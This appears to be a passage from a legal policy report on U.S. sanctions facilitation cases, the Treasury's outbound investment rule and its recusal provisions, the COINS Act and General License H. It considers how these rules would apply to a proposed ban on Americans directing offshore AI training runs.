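TransTel and Adani both agreed to pay their penalties, presumably in part because large international companies need access to dollars and American customers. A small research contractor might be able to manage without either, so a penalty against it could be harder to collect.

### Individuals and foreign affiliates in 2026

Two of OFAC's 2026 cases concern individuals who helped run foreign companies. In the first, a U.S. citizen living abroad was an executive and board member of four real estate companies in Syria, which investors from the United Arab Emirates had set up as joint ventures. Between 2018 and 2021, according to OFAC (2026), the executive approved budgets and expenses, signed financial statements, and took part in hiring and firing. OFAC treated this work as 20 exports of managerial services to Syria, and the executive agreed to pay $3,777,000.

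The violations' only connection with the United States was the person's citizenship. The United States had lifted its sanctions on Syria by the time of the settlement, but OFAC said that this was no defence. Under an AI rule modelled on sanctions, an American who joined an offshore training team and approved its budgets would be in much the same position, and could not count on a later repeal by Congress to excuse earlier violations.

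The second individual was a permanent resident who had co-founded one of Iran's leading software companies in 1987. Mr. Sanctions' *September 10, 2026* (2026), a commentary on OFAC's settlement, reports that this person joined 19 online meetings with the company's senior staff in 2019 and 2020. The meetings covered sales, accounting, personnel and strategy, and the person drafted the agenda for some. OFAC treated each meeting as a separate export of consulting services. It also counted 16 transfers of Iranian dividends into American bank accounts and four purchases of property in Iran, for a total of 39 violations. The person agreed to pay $1,427,230.

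Of these cases, this one most resembles how AI researchers work with distant colleagues, such as in a weekly video meeting between San Francisco and the London team. The adviser's violation consisted of giving "substantive advice, analysis, and information" on calls. The adviser did not sign any of the contracts or lend any of the money that OFAC listed.

In some recent cases involving foreign subsidiaries, OFAC did not have to show that a manager at head office had approved anything, because the Iran and Cuba programmes bind American-owned foreign companies. In August 2026 Rice Lake Weighing Systems, a Wisconsin manufacturer, agreed to pay $60,764 because its Italian subsidiary had sold weighing equipment to Iran through a distributor (OFAC, 2026). In July 2025 Key Holding, a Delaware logistics company, settled for $608,825 over its Colombian subsidiary's shipments to Cuba, according to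 Mondaq. For a lab's own subsidiary, a similar ownership rule would be much easier to enforce than a facilitation ban.

### Penalties and the time limit

The Code of Federal Regulations sets the maximum civil penalty at $377,700 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Agencies normally raise such figures every year for inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026). The maximum criminal penalty for a wilful violation is a $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. A general federal statute allows a larger fine of up to twice the gain from the crime or the loss to others, which is presumably why Schlumberger's fine was exactly double its forfeiture.

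OFAC first sets a base figure for a civil penalty, depending on whether the case is "egregious" and whether the violator reported it voluntarily. If the violator did not, the base is the legal maximum in an egregious case, and in other cases it comes from a schedule based on the value of each transaction. Voluntary disclosure roughly halves the base in either kind of case. OFAC then adjusts the figure for factors such as the violator's cooperation, size and past record, and the harm to the sanctions programme.

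| Case | Egregious | Self-disclosed | Base figure | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Power Industries, 2013 | No | Yes | $1,100,096 | $346,530 |
| CSE TransTel, 2017 | Yes | No | $38,181,161 | $12,027,066 |
| Cameron, 2021 | No | No | $1,423,766 | $1,423,766 |
| Syrian real estate executive, 2026 | Yes | No | $7,554,000 | $3,777,000 |
| Adani, 2026 | Yes | No | $384,208,088 | $275,000,000 |
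| Iranian software adviser, 2026 | Yes | No | $14,730,300 | $1,427,230 |

Cameron paid its full base penalty, but that was only about a sixteenth of the $22.4 million maximum. The Iranian adviser, whose violations OFAC called wilful, paid about a tenth of the base penalty in that case. A penalty would be difficult to predict from these figures.

These caps would deter some kinds of help with AI training more than others. If a lab sent $500 million abroad to pay for a forbidden run, the maximum civil penalty would be $1 billion. But if someone in San Francisco emailed the London team instructions to change its training data, the email would have no obvious transaction value, so the cap would be $377,700. OFAC could count each email or meeting separately, as it did with the Iranian adviser's calls, but the maximum for a hundred of them would still be less than $38 million, which a leading lab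 could treat as a business expense. For direction and advice, the threat of prison would probably matter more than the civil penalty, but a prison sentence requires proof of wilfulness.

The government has ten years to bring a civil or criminal sanctions case. Congress doubled the limit from five years in April 2024, and the longer limit applies to any violation for which the old one had not already expired. OFAC has since extended its record-keeping requirement to ten years to match. The change probably mattered in the case of the Iranian adviser. The old limit would have expired for the last of the 19 meetings by October 2025, eleven months before the settlement, unless the adviser had agreed to pause it. Companies under investigation often sign such "tolling agreements", and OFAC counts them as cooperation. Schlumberger, Cameron, Communications and Power Industries and the executive in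 the Syrian case all signed them.

Because a case can be brought up to ten years later, a lab could face one over a model it had stopped using years earlier, and a researcher could face one after changing employers twice.

### What the evidence consisted of

To penalise facilitation, the government has to show that a U.S. person did something that helped a forbidden deal. In the Cameron and Schlumberger cases, much of the evidence that a U.S. person had acted came from the companies' own controls. Cameron required senior managers to approve large contracts, and Schlumberger required one manager to approve every request for tools, so each approval could be matched to a person with authority. A company could avoid creating such evidence by letting its foreign staff spend without approval, but it would then give up control of the spending, which is roughly what the law is meant to achieve.

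Sometimes the deal itself was obvious, as when Cameron's Romanian staff named the Arctic platform in their emails. In the TransTel case the payment messages did not mention Iran, but OFAC tied them to contracts and purchase orders for Iranian projects. The Adani case depended much more on inference, and OFAC did not need a document that mentioned Iran. The shipping papers listed Sohar, in Oman, as the origin of a refrigerated cargo, but Sohar then had no facilities for exporting refrigerated gas. The certificates of origin had illogical numbers, the ships had switched off or falsified their tracking signals, and the price was too low for Omani gas.

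The government's best evidence that someone had acted knowingly or wilfully was often an attempt at concealment, such as writing "Northern Gulf" instead of Iran. TransTel's managing director and its parent's chief executive had signed a letter promising their bank that they would not route any Iranian business through the bank, and the transfers began less than two months later. The Iranian adviser had co-written a newspaper article in 2000 about the effect of sanctions on Iran's technology industry, and OFAC cited it two decades later as a sign that the adviser knew about the sanctions.

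Much of this evidence came from the violators themselves. Communications and Power Industries reported its own conduct. Cameron reported what Schlumberger's review had found, though OFAC did not count this as voluntary disclosure. After public reports about its gas in June 2025, Adani hired American lawyers to investigate and gave OFAC the results. OFAC had to subpoena both individuals, the Iranian adviser twice because the first reply was incomplete, and the FBI helped with both cases. An AI lab would keep many similar records, such as chip requests and code logs, but the lab or an insider would still have to hand them over, or investigators would have to know to ask for them.

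### The cases that nobody sees

OFAC publishes few cases. *Five Key Takeaways From 2025 U.S. Sanctions Enforcement*, by the law firm Sidley, counts 17 public actions in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 14 in 2025, across all sanctions programmes and kinds of violation. Only some of these involved help to a foreign company.

A low number of published cases could mean that the ban works and American managers stay out of forbidden deals. It could equally mean that a great deal of facilitation goes unreported. The published cases therefore cannot show how much facilitation the ban deters. Estimating that would require something like a random audit of companies with foreign affiliates, or a measure of how their behaviour changed when a facilitation clause took effect.

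The cases that surface are probably unusual. Three of those above involve Schlumberger companies, perhaps more because the group was closely watched than because of its habits. Its 2015 plea agreement required it to report on its compliance and hire an outside consultant. Managers who approve contracts by email are also easier to catch than those who do it in person, so email is probably overrepresented in the evidence. The cases are therefore a better guide to what evidence is enough to prove facilitation than to how people usually facilitate.

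Whistleblowers may make facilitation easier to detect. The Treasury pays them, including those outside the United States, if their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and it opened an online portal for them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Narco Traffickers in the Classroom* (2026). If the number of facilitation cases rises, it will be hard to tell whether more Americans are facilitating or more of their colleagues are reporting them.

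## What "knowingly directing" means in the outbound investment rule

OFAC has penalised Americans for approving contracts, referring orders and giving advice on video calls. The ban on "knowingly directing" in the Treasury's outbound investment rule is narrower and would not apply to many of those people.

The ban on knowingly directing is needed because investment firms hire internationally. The rule stops an American venture fund from buying shares in a Chinese company that builds quantum computers, but a fund in Luxembourg may still buy them. Without the ban, an American partner at the Luxembourg fund could choose the company and approve the purchase, and the rule would keep out American money but not American judgement or contacts.

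### Authority, and its use

Under section 850.303(a) of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Knowingly directing an otherwise prohibited transaction* (2024), an American directs a deal by having authority at a foreign firm, alone or as part of a group, and using it to "direct, order, decide upon, or approve" the deal. A partner with one of seven votes on an investment committee has this authority, even if the other six could approve a purchase without that vote. Officers, directors, and anyone else with "executive responsibilities" at the firm have it because of their posts.

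The U.S. Treasury Department gives the example of an American officer of a foreign company who sits on its investment committee. The company's leaders discuss buying shares in a private company that develops a quantum computer. The American joins the discussion and votes in favour, knowing that the rule would forbid a U.S. person from buying the shares. The American has broken the rule, even though the whole committee made the decision.

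Having a post is not enough without some use of it. An American director who was on holiday when the board approved the purchase has not approved anything. A director who argued against the purchase and lost the vote has presumably not approved it either, but section 850.303 does not mention dissenters, and a cautious lawyer would tell the director to stay out of the discussion altogether. (An American who steps out of a decision in the way the section prescribes, known as recusal, does not break the rule.)

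"Executive responsibilities" is the vaguest part of the test, and section 850.303 does not define it. Investment firms rarely need a definition, because the people who approve their deals usually have titles and sit on committees. At an AI lab, a senior researcher with no corporate office may decide which data a training run uses, when to restart it after a failure and whether to abandon it. That researcher seems to "substantially participate in decisions" on the lab's behalf, which is how the section first describes authority. But the next sentence lists only officers, directors and people with executive responsibilities. If that list is complete, the researcher might fall outside it despite knowing the most about the run.

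### The analyst and the partner

Suppose the Luxembourg fund is considering a Chinese company in which Americans may not invest, and two Americans work on the deal. An analyst visits the company, goes through its accounts, estimates its value and writes a memo urging the fund to buy. A partner reads the memo for ten minutes and votes yes. The partner has broken the rule but the analyst has not, even though the analyst did nearly all of the work and may have decided the outcome.

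The Treasury gives the example of an American accountant at a foreign company who checks a target's finances on management's instructions. The company then makes an investment that would be illegal for a U.S. person. Unless there are other relevant facts, the accountant has not directed the investment, because they had no authority to make decisions for the company.

OFAC would probably treat the analyst differently, because its Sudan interpretation exempted only clerical work and reporting, and a memo recommending the deal is neither.

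For offshore training, much depends on which approach Congress copied. Most of the Americans who might help a team of foreign researchers in London would be engineers fixing its code or researchers suggesting experiments. They resemble the analyst much more than the partner, and a directing clause would let them keep helping. It would bind perhaps a few dozen executives at each lab. That has some advantages, because a lab could identify those executives, train them and check their calendars, and junior employees would not have to worry about prison for answering a colleague's question. But junior staff may know things that a foreign team badly needs, and a rule that binds only their bosses would do little to stop them sharing that knowledge.

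### Head office and the paying customer

The American must also hold that authority at the foreign firm, so the clause fits Americans who work inside the firm better than those who control it from outside. OFAC could penalise Cameron for its managers' approvals whether or not any of them had a post at the Romanian subsidiary, but under the directing clause their posts would matter. The managers arguably took part in decisions on the subsidiary's behalf, because it needed their approval. But if none of them was an officer or director there, they could have replied that they had no executive responsibilities at the subsidiary.

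The Treasury mostly deals with parent companies through a separate duty in section 850.302, which requires them to take all reasonable steps to stop their controlled foreign entities from making deals that the rule would prohibit for a U.S. person. A parent must also notify the Treasury when such an entity makes a deal that a U.S. person would have to report.

Neither duty covers an American who is only a customer. Suppose a lab in San Francisco hires an independent Norwegian company to train a model, and the contract specifies the model's size, its data and the deadline. The lab has not made a decision on the Norwegian company's behalf, even though in everyday English it ordered the training run, because that company's directors decided to accept the contract. A clause copied word for word from section 850.303 would therefore not cover a lab that spun off its London team and then became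 the team's only customer. To cover that lab, Congress would need a separate ban on paying for the run.

### What the American has to know

Unlike the facilitation clause, the directing clause applies only if the American knows, at the time of the deal, that the rule would prohibit a U.S. person from making it.

Section 850.216 defines knowledge to include actual knowledge of a fact, awareness that it is highly probable, and "reason to know" it. Under section 850.104, the Treasury may decide that an American had reason to know something if a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal would have revealed it. The Treasury considers what the investor asked the target company, what assurances the investor obtained in the contract, and what public information was available. It also considers whether the investor ignored warning signs or avoided finding out, so the partner in Luxembourg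 cannot escape liability by refusing to read the analyst's memo.

The rule uses a stricter standard for one duty. A U.S. person who makes an investment and later discovers a fact that would have made it notifiable or prohibited has 30 days to tell the Treasury. This duty requires "actual knowledge", which the Treasury has explained does not include reason to know. Section 850.303 uses only the word "knows", so the broader meaning, which includes reason to know, presumably applies to directing.

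Two of the Treasury's examples show that a prospectus can affect whether the rule covers a purchase. In both, an American buys shares in a foreign company that is not itself restricted but has Chinese subsidiaries working on restricted technology. The rule does not cover the purchase if the American makes proper inquiries and has no reason to think that the money is meant for those subsidiaries. It does cover the purchase if the company's prospectus says that it is raising money partly to fund them. These examples are about investing rather than directing, but the same definition of knowledge applies to both.

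A ban on paying for offshore training would run into the same problem. A lab that wired money to a foreign developer and named the training run in the contract would be easy to catch. But a lab that bought shares in the developer "for general corporate purposes" might be able to claim it did not know how the developer would spend the money, unless its emails or board papers showed otherwise, and for some investors that claim would be true.

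The clause also covers only what the investor knew or could have foreseen at the time of the deal. Suppose the partner votes to invest in a company that makes warehouse software, and a year later the company starts developing surveillance systems. The partner has not broken the rule unless the change was foreseeable when the fund invested, and the Treasury has said that investors need not keep monitoring a company afterwards. That works for investments, which have a completion date. A training run lasts weeks or months, and its size can change along the way. An American director might approve a run below the legal limit and learn in the third week that the team intends to exceed it. If the law covered only what the director knew on the day of approval, the director could do nothing and still comply.

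The clause is less clear about an American who knows all the facts about the target but has never heard of the outbound rule. Read literally, section 850.303 requires the American to know that the deal "would be a prohibited transaction", which is partly a legal conclusion. But the definition of knowledge refers to facts and circumstances, and anyone who approves investments in Chinese technology for a living has reason to look up the law. Ignorance of the rule would probably not protect the American from a civil penalty, but it might help against a criminal charge, which requires wilfulness.

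The government can probably prove knowledge easily when it pursues someone who ordered a large training run, because nobody approves several hundred million dollars of computing without knowing roughly what it is for.

### Only listed investments count

The outbound rule covers buying shares or rights that can convert into shares, making loans that carry certain ownership-like rights, forming joint ventures, building or expanding operations in China, and investing in some foreign funds as a limited partner (a passive investor). The other party must be Chinese or closely connected to China, and must do the kinds of semiconductor, quantum technology or AI work listed in the rule.

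For AI, the current ban applies to companies that develop systems for certain military, intelligence or mass-surveillance uses, or systems trained with more than 10^25 computational operations. The limit falls to 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors only have to notify the Treasury about some companies with less capable systems, such as those trained with more than 10^23 operations.

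The rule does not cover the London training run, because training a model is not an investment and the London team is not connected to China.

The rule does not stop Americans from training models for Chinese companies either. The Treasury has confirmed that Americans may work for companies that make or receive restricted investments. Under this rule, an American could become chief scientist of a Chinese AI developer and order its biggest training run, though export controls might prevent this. The directing clause would apply only if the chief scientist helped decide on an investment, for example by voting for the developer to buy shares in a rival that Americans may not invest in.

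The rule also doesn't cover technology licences, consulting contracts or purchases of goods, unless they amount to one of the listed investments or someone uses them to evade the rule. In its July 2024 proposal, the Treasury Department said that routine technology licensing within a company would not usually be covered. In the preamble to the final rule, it added that giving a company access to expertise or professional networks is not a covered transaction.

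Similarly, a bank that transfers the money for someone else's banned investment has not made an investment itself, even if it knows what the money is for. An investment bank may also help a restricted Chinese company sell its shares to the public, as long as it does not acquire any of them in the process. OFAC treats payments very differently, as it did in the CSE TransTel case.

The permission to share expertise is odd, given why the government adopted the rule. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) argues that American investors often bring more than money, including "managerial assistance", contacts and easier access to talent. Yet the rule allows an American to join a Chinese company as a manager, and that person may bring most of these benefits without investing.

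There is a reasonable case for the Treasury's choice to regulate investment rather than the sharing of expertise. An investment has a date, a value and signed documents, so an investor can check it against a rule and the government can investigate it afterwards. Expertise has none of these, and a ban on sharing it would cover many ordinary jobs. Investors also have a continuing financial reason to help the companies they invest in. Investment may therefore be a good enough stand-in for help in general.

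That reasoning does not carry over well to an offshore training team. The government's main worry would be the training run itself, and American money is only one thing that might make it possible. If a directing clause covered only a list of investments, the lab could lawfully give the London team its code and advice as long as it did not buy shares. The clause would have to bar Americans from directing the training run.

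Under the Treasury's guidance on the rule, a company "develops" an AI system if it works on the system at any stage before mass production. This includes designing a system or substantially modifying someone else's, for instance by removing its safeguards. If a ban on developing dangerous models used a similar definition, a lab could not avoid it by having its London team retrain a finished model.

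### What the COINS Act changed

Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 through the COINS Act, which extends the directing provision to notifiable deals, whereas section 850.303 covers only prohibited ones. Under the Act, the provision no longer applies where the foreign firm is only taking a limited-partner stake in a foreign fund.

An American fund that buys into a Chinese chip designer must notify the Treasury even if the designer's products are not advanced enough for the investment to be banned. If a Luxembourg fund makes the same purchase, an American partner there who approves it has no such duty today. Under the new law's extension, the partner would presumably have to report the deal, and the Treasury would learn about investments that no American currently has to report.

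Foreign employers may dislike this because a partner would have to give the U.S. government details of a deal that the fund regards as confidential. Some funds might respond by keeping Americans off their investment committees. The Treasury might welcome that, since Americans would then have no part in the decision, but it would get no report, and the excluded Americans would be worse off.

The change for limited partners removes a more remote kind of direction. Suppose an American manages investments for a sovereign wealth fund in the Gulf and commits some of its money to a venture fund in Hong Kong that plans to back AI companies. The American chooses the venture fund, but the venture fund's managers choose the companies, often a year or more later. Under section 850.303, the government would have to show that the American knew at the time that the commitment would count as a prohibited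 deal. Congress may have thought this too speculative.

### The October 2026 proposal

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed regulations to carry out the COINS Act, in a new Part 851 of the same title of the Code. The current rules will stay in force until the new ones take effect, and will still govern deals made before then. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) keeps definitions and concepts from the current rules where the Act allows, so the final regulations will probably test an American's authority in much the same way, apart from the two changes Congress made.

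The proposal would replace the current mixture of bans and notifications with a ban on investment in any covered company that develops a "super intelligence system", according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The term is President Trump's preferred name for ordinary AI, as Wiseman and Tang (2026) explain in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, and does not mean a machine that outperforms humans.

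The proposal would make the directing ban much broader for AI and easier to enforce. The partner in Luxembourg can now say that the fund could not tell how much computing a Chinese company had used, which may well be true, because companies often keep such figures secret. Under the proposal, knowing that the company developed AI would satisfy the knowledge requirement, and most companies that develop AI advertise it. Congress could not simplify a ban on large training runs in this way without banning small ones too.

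The proposal also covers more countries and technologies. According to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), it adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to a list that had covered China, and adds biotechnology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered technologies. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has generally been relaxed about technology controls.

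But the programme would still be about investment. Liu (2026), in *Treasury sweeps biotech into proposed COINS Act restrictions*, reports that large drug companies could keep licensing medicines from Chinese firms, even though the proposal would ban many investments in the same field. If the Treasury treated AI the same way, an American developer could still, subject to export controls, license its technology to a company whose shares it could not buy.

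Public comments close on 7 December 2026, and the Act requires final regulations by 13 March 2027. The Treasury could still narrow the AI ban before then.

### Enforcement so far

By May 2025 the Treasury was already contacting American venture capital and private equity firms about investments that the rule might cover, according to *Outbound enforcement has started; Treasury contacting U.S. investors* (2025). The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months.

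The Treasury's first penalty under the rule became public on 7 October 2026. *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* (2026), by the law firm Simpson Thacher, dates it to July. The Treasury penalized Amidi, an American company whose group does business as the start-up investor Plug and Play Tech Center, for not notifying it of a subsidiary's investment. The subsidiary, a Chinese fund, had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The penalty was $200,000, more than twice the value of the investment, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

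This case concerned a parent's duty to report, and the Treasury did not need to show that any American had directed the investment. No public case has yet tested section 850.303, so nobody knows how the Treasury would prove that someone had executive responsibilities, or how senior an American would have to be for the Treasury to pursue a case.

The Treasury found the Noematrix deal through its own market monitoring, whereas many of OFAC's facilitation cases relied on what companies reported or handed over. Monitoring should also detect some investments by foreign funds, because the sale of a stake in a start-up often becomes public. It would not show which members of a committee in Luxembourg voted for the purchase. The Treasury would need the fund's minutes for that, and the fund is a foreign company with no duty to report to it. The Treasury could subpoena the American partner, but the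 partner may not have kept a copy.

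## When foreign staff may lawfully take over

Under the outbound rule, the Luxembourg fund's foreign partners may go ahead with the Chinese deal if the American partner takes no part in it. The rule lists what the American must stay out of. Sanctions law is stricter, and an American who steps aside so that one particular deal can go through may break the law by doing so.

### Recusal under the outbound rule

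Under section 850.303(b) of the Code of Federal Regulations, Americans with authority at a foreign firm have not directed a deal if they stay out of three activities. They may not take part in the formal approval or decision-making, which includes making a recommendation. They may not review, edit, comment on, approve or sign the deal's documents. They also may not negotiate with the company the firm wants to invest in. The Treasury Department explained in the preamble to the final rule that an American who does any one of these things loses the protection.

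A partner who loses the protection has not necessarily broken the rule. If they correct a date in a draft contract and then leave the deal to others, the government would still have to show that the partner used their authority to direct or approve the purchase. But the partner would have to argue the point, which recusal is meant to avoid.

Suppose the Luxembourg fund is considering buying shares in a Chinese company that builds quantum computers, and its five-member investment committee needs three votes to approve a purchase. Two members are U.S. persons: an American who lives in Luxembourg and a Brazilian who works in New York on a visa. If both stay out of the decision, the other three may approve the purchase and the fund may complete it, because the fund is not a U.S. person. If the American stays out but the Brazilian votes yes from New York, only the Brazilian breaks the rule. The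 fund still owns the shares, and the Treasury has said that penalties for directing fall on the U.S. person who did it.

The Brazilian could instead fly to Luxembourg and vote there, since a foreigner on a visa is a U.S. person only while in the United States. When commenters asked about foreigners who sign papers while passing through the country, the Treasury replied that "advance planning" could solve the problem. So the Treasury probably does not object to a traveller who waits until after the trip to sign. Someone who lives in New York and leaves for a single vote is a harder case.

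If the committee needed four votes, the three foreign members could not approve the purchase unless the fund's voting rules changed. Section 850.303(b) does not mention such changes. The two U.S. persons would be wise to stay out of any rule change too, because lowering the threshold for one deal is arguably part of approving it.

A more common difficulty is timing. An American may learn that a company does restricted work only by reading the deal's documents, and by then has already done something on the Treasury's list. Several commenters asked when an American would have to step out, and the Treasury responded by listing activities without naming a stage of the deal. Because the rule depends on knowledge, an American who read the documents without knowing what the company did has probably not broken it, but a careful fund would check each target before its U.S. staff saw anything.

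### Where recusal does not help

Recusal protects only the person who steps out, not other people or the deal itself. This limit matters most when an American company controls the foreign firm. If the Luxembourg fund were a subsidiary of a Delaware company, the parent would have to take all reasonable steps to prevent the purchase even if every U.S. person at the fund recused. The Treasury looks at whether the parent made compliance agreements with the subsidiary, used its shareholder rights, trained staff, and set up and audited internal controls.

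One commenter suggested letting controlled foreign companies make these deals as long as someone notified the Treasury. The Treasury refused, because an American company could then do through a subsidiary what it could not do itself. The COINS Act is stricter, since the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments* (2025) lets the Treasury apply the ban to a U.S. person "including its controlled foreign entities", whatever steps the parent took. Foreign staff can therefore take over a banned investment only at a firm that no U.S. person controls.

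The restrictions on a recused American also end when the deal closes. Some commenters wanted recusal to cover managing the investment afterwards, but the Treasury thought this unnecessary because its definition of directing covers nothing after the deal. An American who stayed out of the vote on the quantum computer company can help manage the fund's stake the following week, as long as this does not lead to another restricted investment. This is a considerable gap, because the Treasury had justified the programme partly by the managerial help that American investors bring. The same gap would be worse for a training run, since an American could stay out of the decision to start the run and then manage it from the second day.

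Americans may soon have to recuse themselves from more deals, because the COINS Act extends the directing provision to notifiable deals. Law firms disagree about what this will require. Sidley's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2026) presumes that an American who directs such a deal will have to notify the Treasury. According to Baker McKenzie's *President Trump Signs COINS Act Codifying and Expanding Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), American directors and officers will have to recuse themselves from these deals too. Sidley's reading seems more natural, because it would be odd to forbid an American to direct a deal that the same American could lawfully make. Some Americans would probably recuse themselves anyway to avoid reporting.

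The Act's clause on directing, which the legal research service Counsel Stack reproduces, does not mention recusal. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal generally keeps the current concepts where the Act allows, so recusal will probably survive, but only in the regulations.

### Why the Treasury kept it

In its July 2024 proposal, the Treasury Department said it included recusal to avoid "broad implications on the employment of U.S. persons". Without recusal, a foreign fund that sometimes bought into restricted Chinese companies would have had good reason not to appoint an American partner. Americans already in such posts might have felt obliged to resign, as some American staff of Chinese chip firms did after a stricter export-control rule in 2022.

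Some commenters argued that, even with recusal, the proposal on a broad reading could stop an American from holding an executive role at any foreign company. Several asked the Treasury Department to delete the language covering Americans who "substantially participate" in decisions or who act "as part of a group". The Treasury refused, because committees often make investment decisions and a rule that ignored them would be easy to exploit.

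The final rule did make two concessions. It dropped "senior advisors" at foreign firms, whom the proposal had covered, after a commenter pointed out that advisers usually have no authority to exercise. It also added the list of three activities, where the proposal had said only that an American could recuse from an investment.

The Treasury defends this result by arguing that an American who follows the list can do an executive's job at a foreign firm without accidentally directing a banned deal. It refused to replace the list with a test that weighed all the facts and circumstances, which it considered less clear.

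The obvious objection to recusal is that the deal goes ahead anyway. In the five-member example, the Chinese company gets the same money from the same fund, and the only difference is that two people recused themselves. None of the comments on recusal summarised in the Treasury's final rule raised this objection. The commenters wanted clearer guidance or a lighter burden, which is unsurprising if most of them expected to have to comply.

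The objection is weaker than it looks, because the programme is meant to keep American money, and the help that comes with it, out of certain Chinese companies. It never targeted a Luxembourg fund's money. Recusal mostly removes the American's judgement and contacts from the deal. This makes no difference to the Chinese company if the other three members understand quantum computing just as well, but the fund may decide not to buy if only the American could tell a working machine from an impressive demonstration.

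A ban on large training runs would have a different purpose, since the government would object to the run itself, whoever ordered it. If an American executive recused themselves and the London researchers trained the same model, everyone would have complied, but the ban would have achieved very little. Recusal makes more sense as a way to protect people such as an American on the board of an independent French developer, who could stay on the board when the company planned a run that U.S. law barred Americans from joining.

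### Changing the procedure under sanctions law

Foreign companies often need an American shareholder's approval for large contracts. The shareholder cannot approve a contract with an Iranian customer, but it might consider waiving the requirement. The Treasury Department's *Facilitation; change of policies and procedures; referral of business opportunities offshore*, section 560.417 of the Iran regulations, treats such a waiver as facilitation. A U.S. person may not change its own procedures, or a foreign affiliate's, so that the affiliate can accept a specific Iranian contract without an approval it used to need. It also may not change a particular affiliate's procedures specifically to facilitate forbidden deals. The section also bans referring Iranian orders to a foreigner when the U.S. person could not fill them itself, as Communications and Power Industries did.

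Suppose an American company owns 40 per cent of a German pump maker, which needs the American company's consent for any contract above €5 million. (The stake is too small for the Iran regulations to bind the pump maker itself, unless the American company controls it in some other way.) An Iranian refinery offers a contract worth €8 million. The American company may not consent, and it may not raise the limit to €10 million to make its consent unnecessary. But if the limit had already been €10 million for years, the pump maker could sign the contract without the American company breaking the regulations.

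The law is less certain in cases between these two. The American company might raise the limit for all its affiliates worldwide, for ordinary business reasons, a year before the refinery makes its offer. That change is probably lawful because it does not concern a specific contract or affiliate, but the section's list only gives examples, and OFAC could treat other changes as facilitation. An email mentioning Iranian customers would make the company's position much worse.

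TURBOFAC points out that the section's wording seems to make a policy change count as facilitation even if no deal follows. This is unusual, because facilitation cases normally identify a forbidden deal that the American helped with. TURBOFAC suggests that OFAC may see the change as an attempt to break the rules, and reports that OFAC has charged people with attempted facilitation. On that view, the American company would be liable as soon as it raised the limit, even if the refinery then bought its pumps from someone else.

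OFAC draws a similar line for Americans who work at foreign companies. In June 2016, after the nuclear agreement had allowed many foreign firms back into Iran, OFAC advised them to adopt a "blanket recusal policy" that would keep U.S. persons out of all business involving Iran, and said that doing so would not break the rules. But it warned that "case-by-case abstentions" could count as facilitation or as exporting a service, depending on the facts. OFAC did not explain why, but presumably an American who abstains so that one deal can pass is doing much the same as a shareholder who waives its consent.

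If the five-member committee in Luxembourg were considering a hotel in Iran, the two U.S. persons could not safely recuse themselves from that deal alone. The fund would need an existing policy that kept them out of all Iranian business, and the other three could then decide. For the Chinese quantum computer company, the outbound rule recommends recusal from the single deal. So a fund that applied its sanctions policy to restricted Chinese investments would probably be safe, but one that applied its outbound policy to Iran might not be.

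The two bans also treat ordinary management differently. The Treasury has said that an American who approves a foreign firm's annual budget, staffing or procurement is unlikely to be directing a banned investment. But under sanctions law, it is still unclear whether approving a budget that includes some Iranian revenue is facilitation.

OFAC acknowledged that some countries' laws do not let an executive withdraw from a company's decisions, and told anyone affected to consult a lawyer or ask it for guidance. An American executive in such a country might therefore be unable to satisfy both governments. OFAC now keeps this advice online only as a record of what it allowed while the nuclear agreement was in force. But the facilitation ban behind it is older and still applies, so a company has some reason to expect OFAC to take the same view today.

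Once a training ban was in force, a clause like section 560.417 would stop a lab in San Francisco from waiving its approval of the London team's chip requests, but it would not affect a lab that had already given London its own budget. If Congress debated the ban for a year, labs would have that year to hand over budgets, and many would also have innocent reasons to do so. The Treasury Department foresaw a similar problem with investments. Its 2024 proposal would have exempted existing commitments only if investors had made them before the president's order of 9 August 2023, so that nobody had a reason to make new ones while the rules were pending. An AI statute could similarly disregard any authority that a lab gave its foreign staff after the bill was introduced.

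### General License H as a test

General License H, which temporarily allowed American companies' foreign subsidiaries to trade with Iran, is the clearest example of OFAC permitting a handover to foreign staff. That permission alone would have been of little use to many subsidiaries, because if a subsidiary needed head office's approval for its contracts, head office could neither approve an Iranian one nor waive the requirement. OFAC therefore also authorised American parents to change their own procedures and their subsidiaries' "to the extent necessary" for the permitted trade, changes that section 560.417 otherwise forbids.

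In its published answers, OFAC interpreted this part of the licence generously. It covered senior managers and ordinary employees of the parent or the subsidiary, as well as outside lawyers and consultants. They could train staff in the new procedures, and even change the procedures so that a subsidiary could open an office in Iran. Covington's *US Treasury Department Publishes New Guidance on Iran Sanctions Relief* (2016) reports that OFAC later clarified that the permission was not limited to a single change, so a parent could correct mistakes later.

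The ban on taking part in day-to-day Iranian business covered Americans employed by the subsidiary as well as those at head office. An American sales director at an English subsidiary could help design the new system, but then had to pass every Iranian customer to a foreign colleague.

The licence also restricted the subsidiary, which could not use it to send American goods to Iran or move money through American banks, and could not deal with the Iranian military or police or with anyone on the sanctions list. The American parent owed the civil penalty for any breach, even though its American managers could not run the business, so it had a strong reason to write the procedures carefully at the start.

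OFAC revoked the licence on 27 June 2018, after the United States left the nuclear agreement. OFAC (2018) gave the subsidiaries, and the foreign staff who had lawfully taken over under the licence, until 4 November to wind down their Iranian business.

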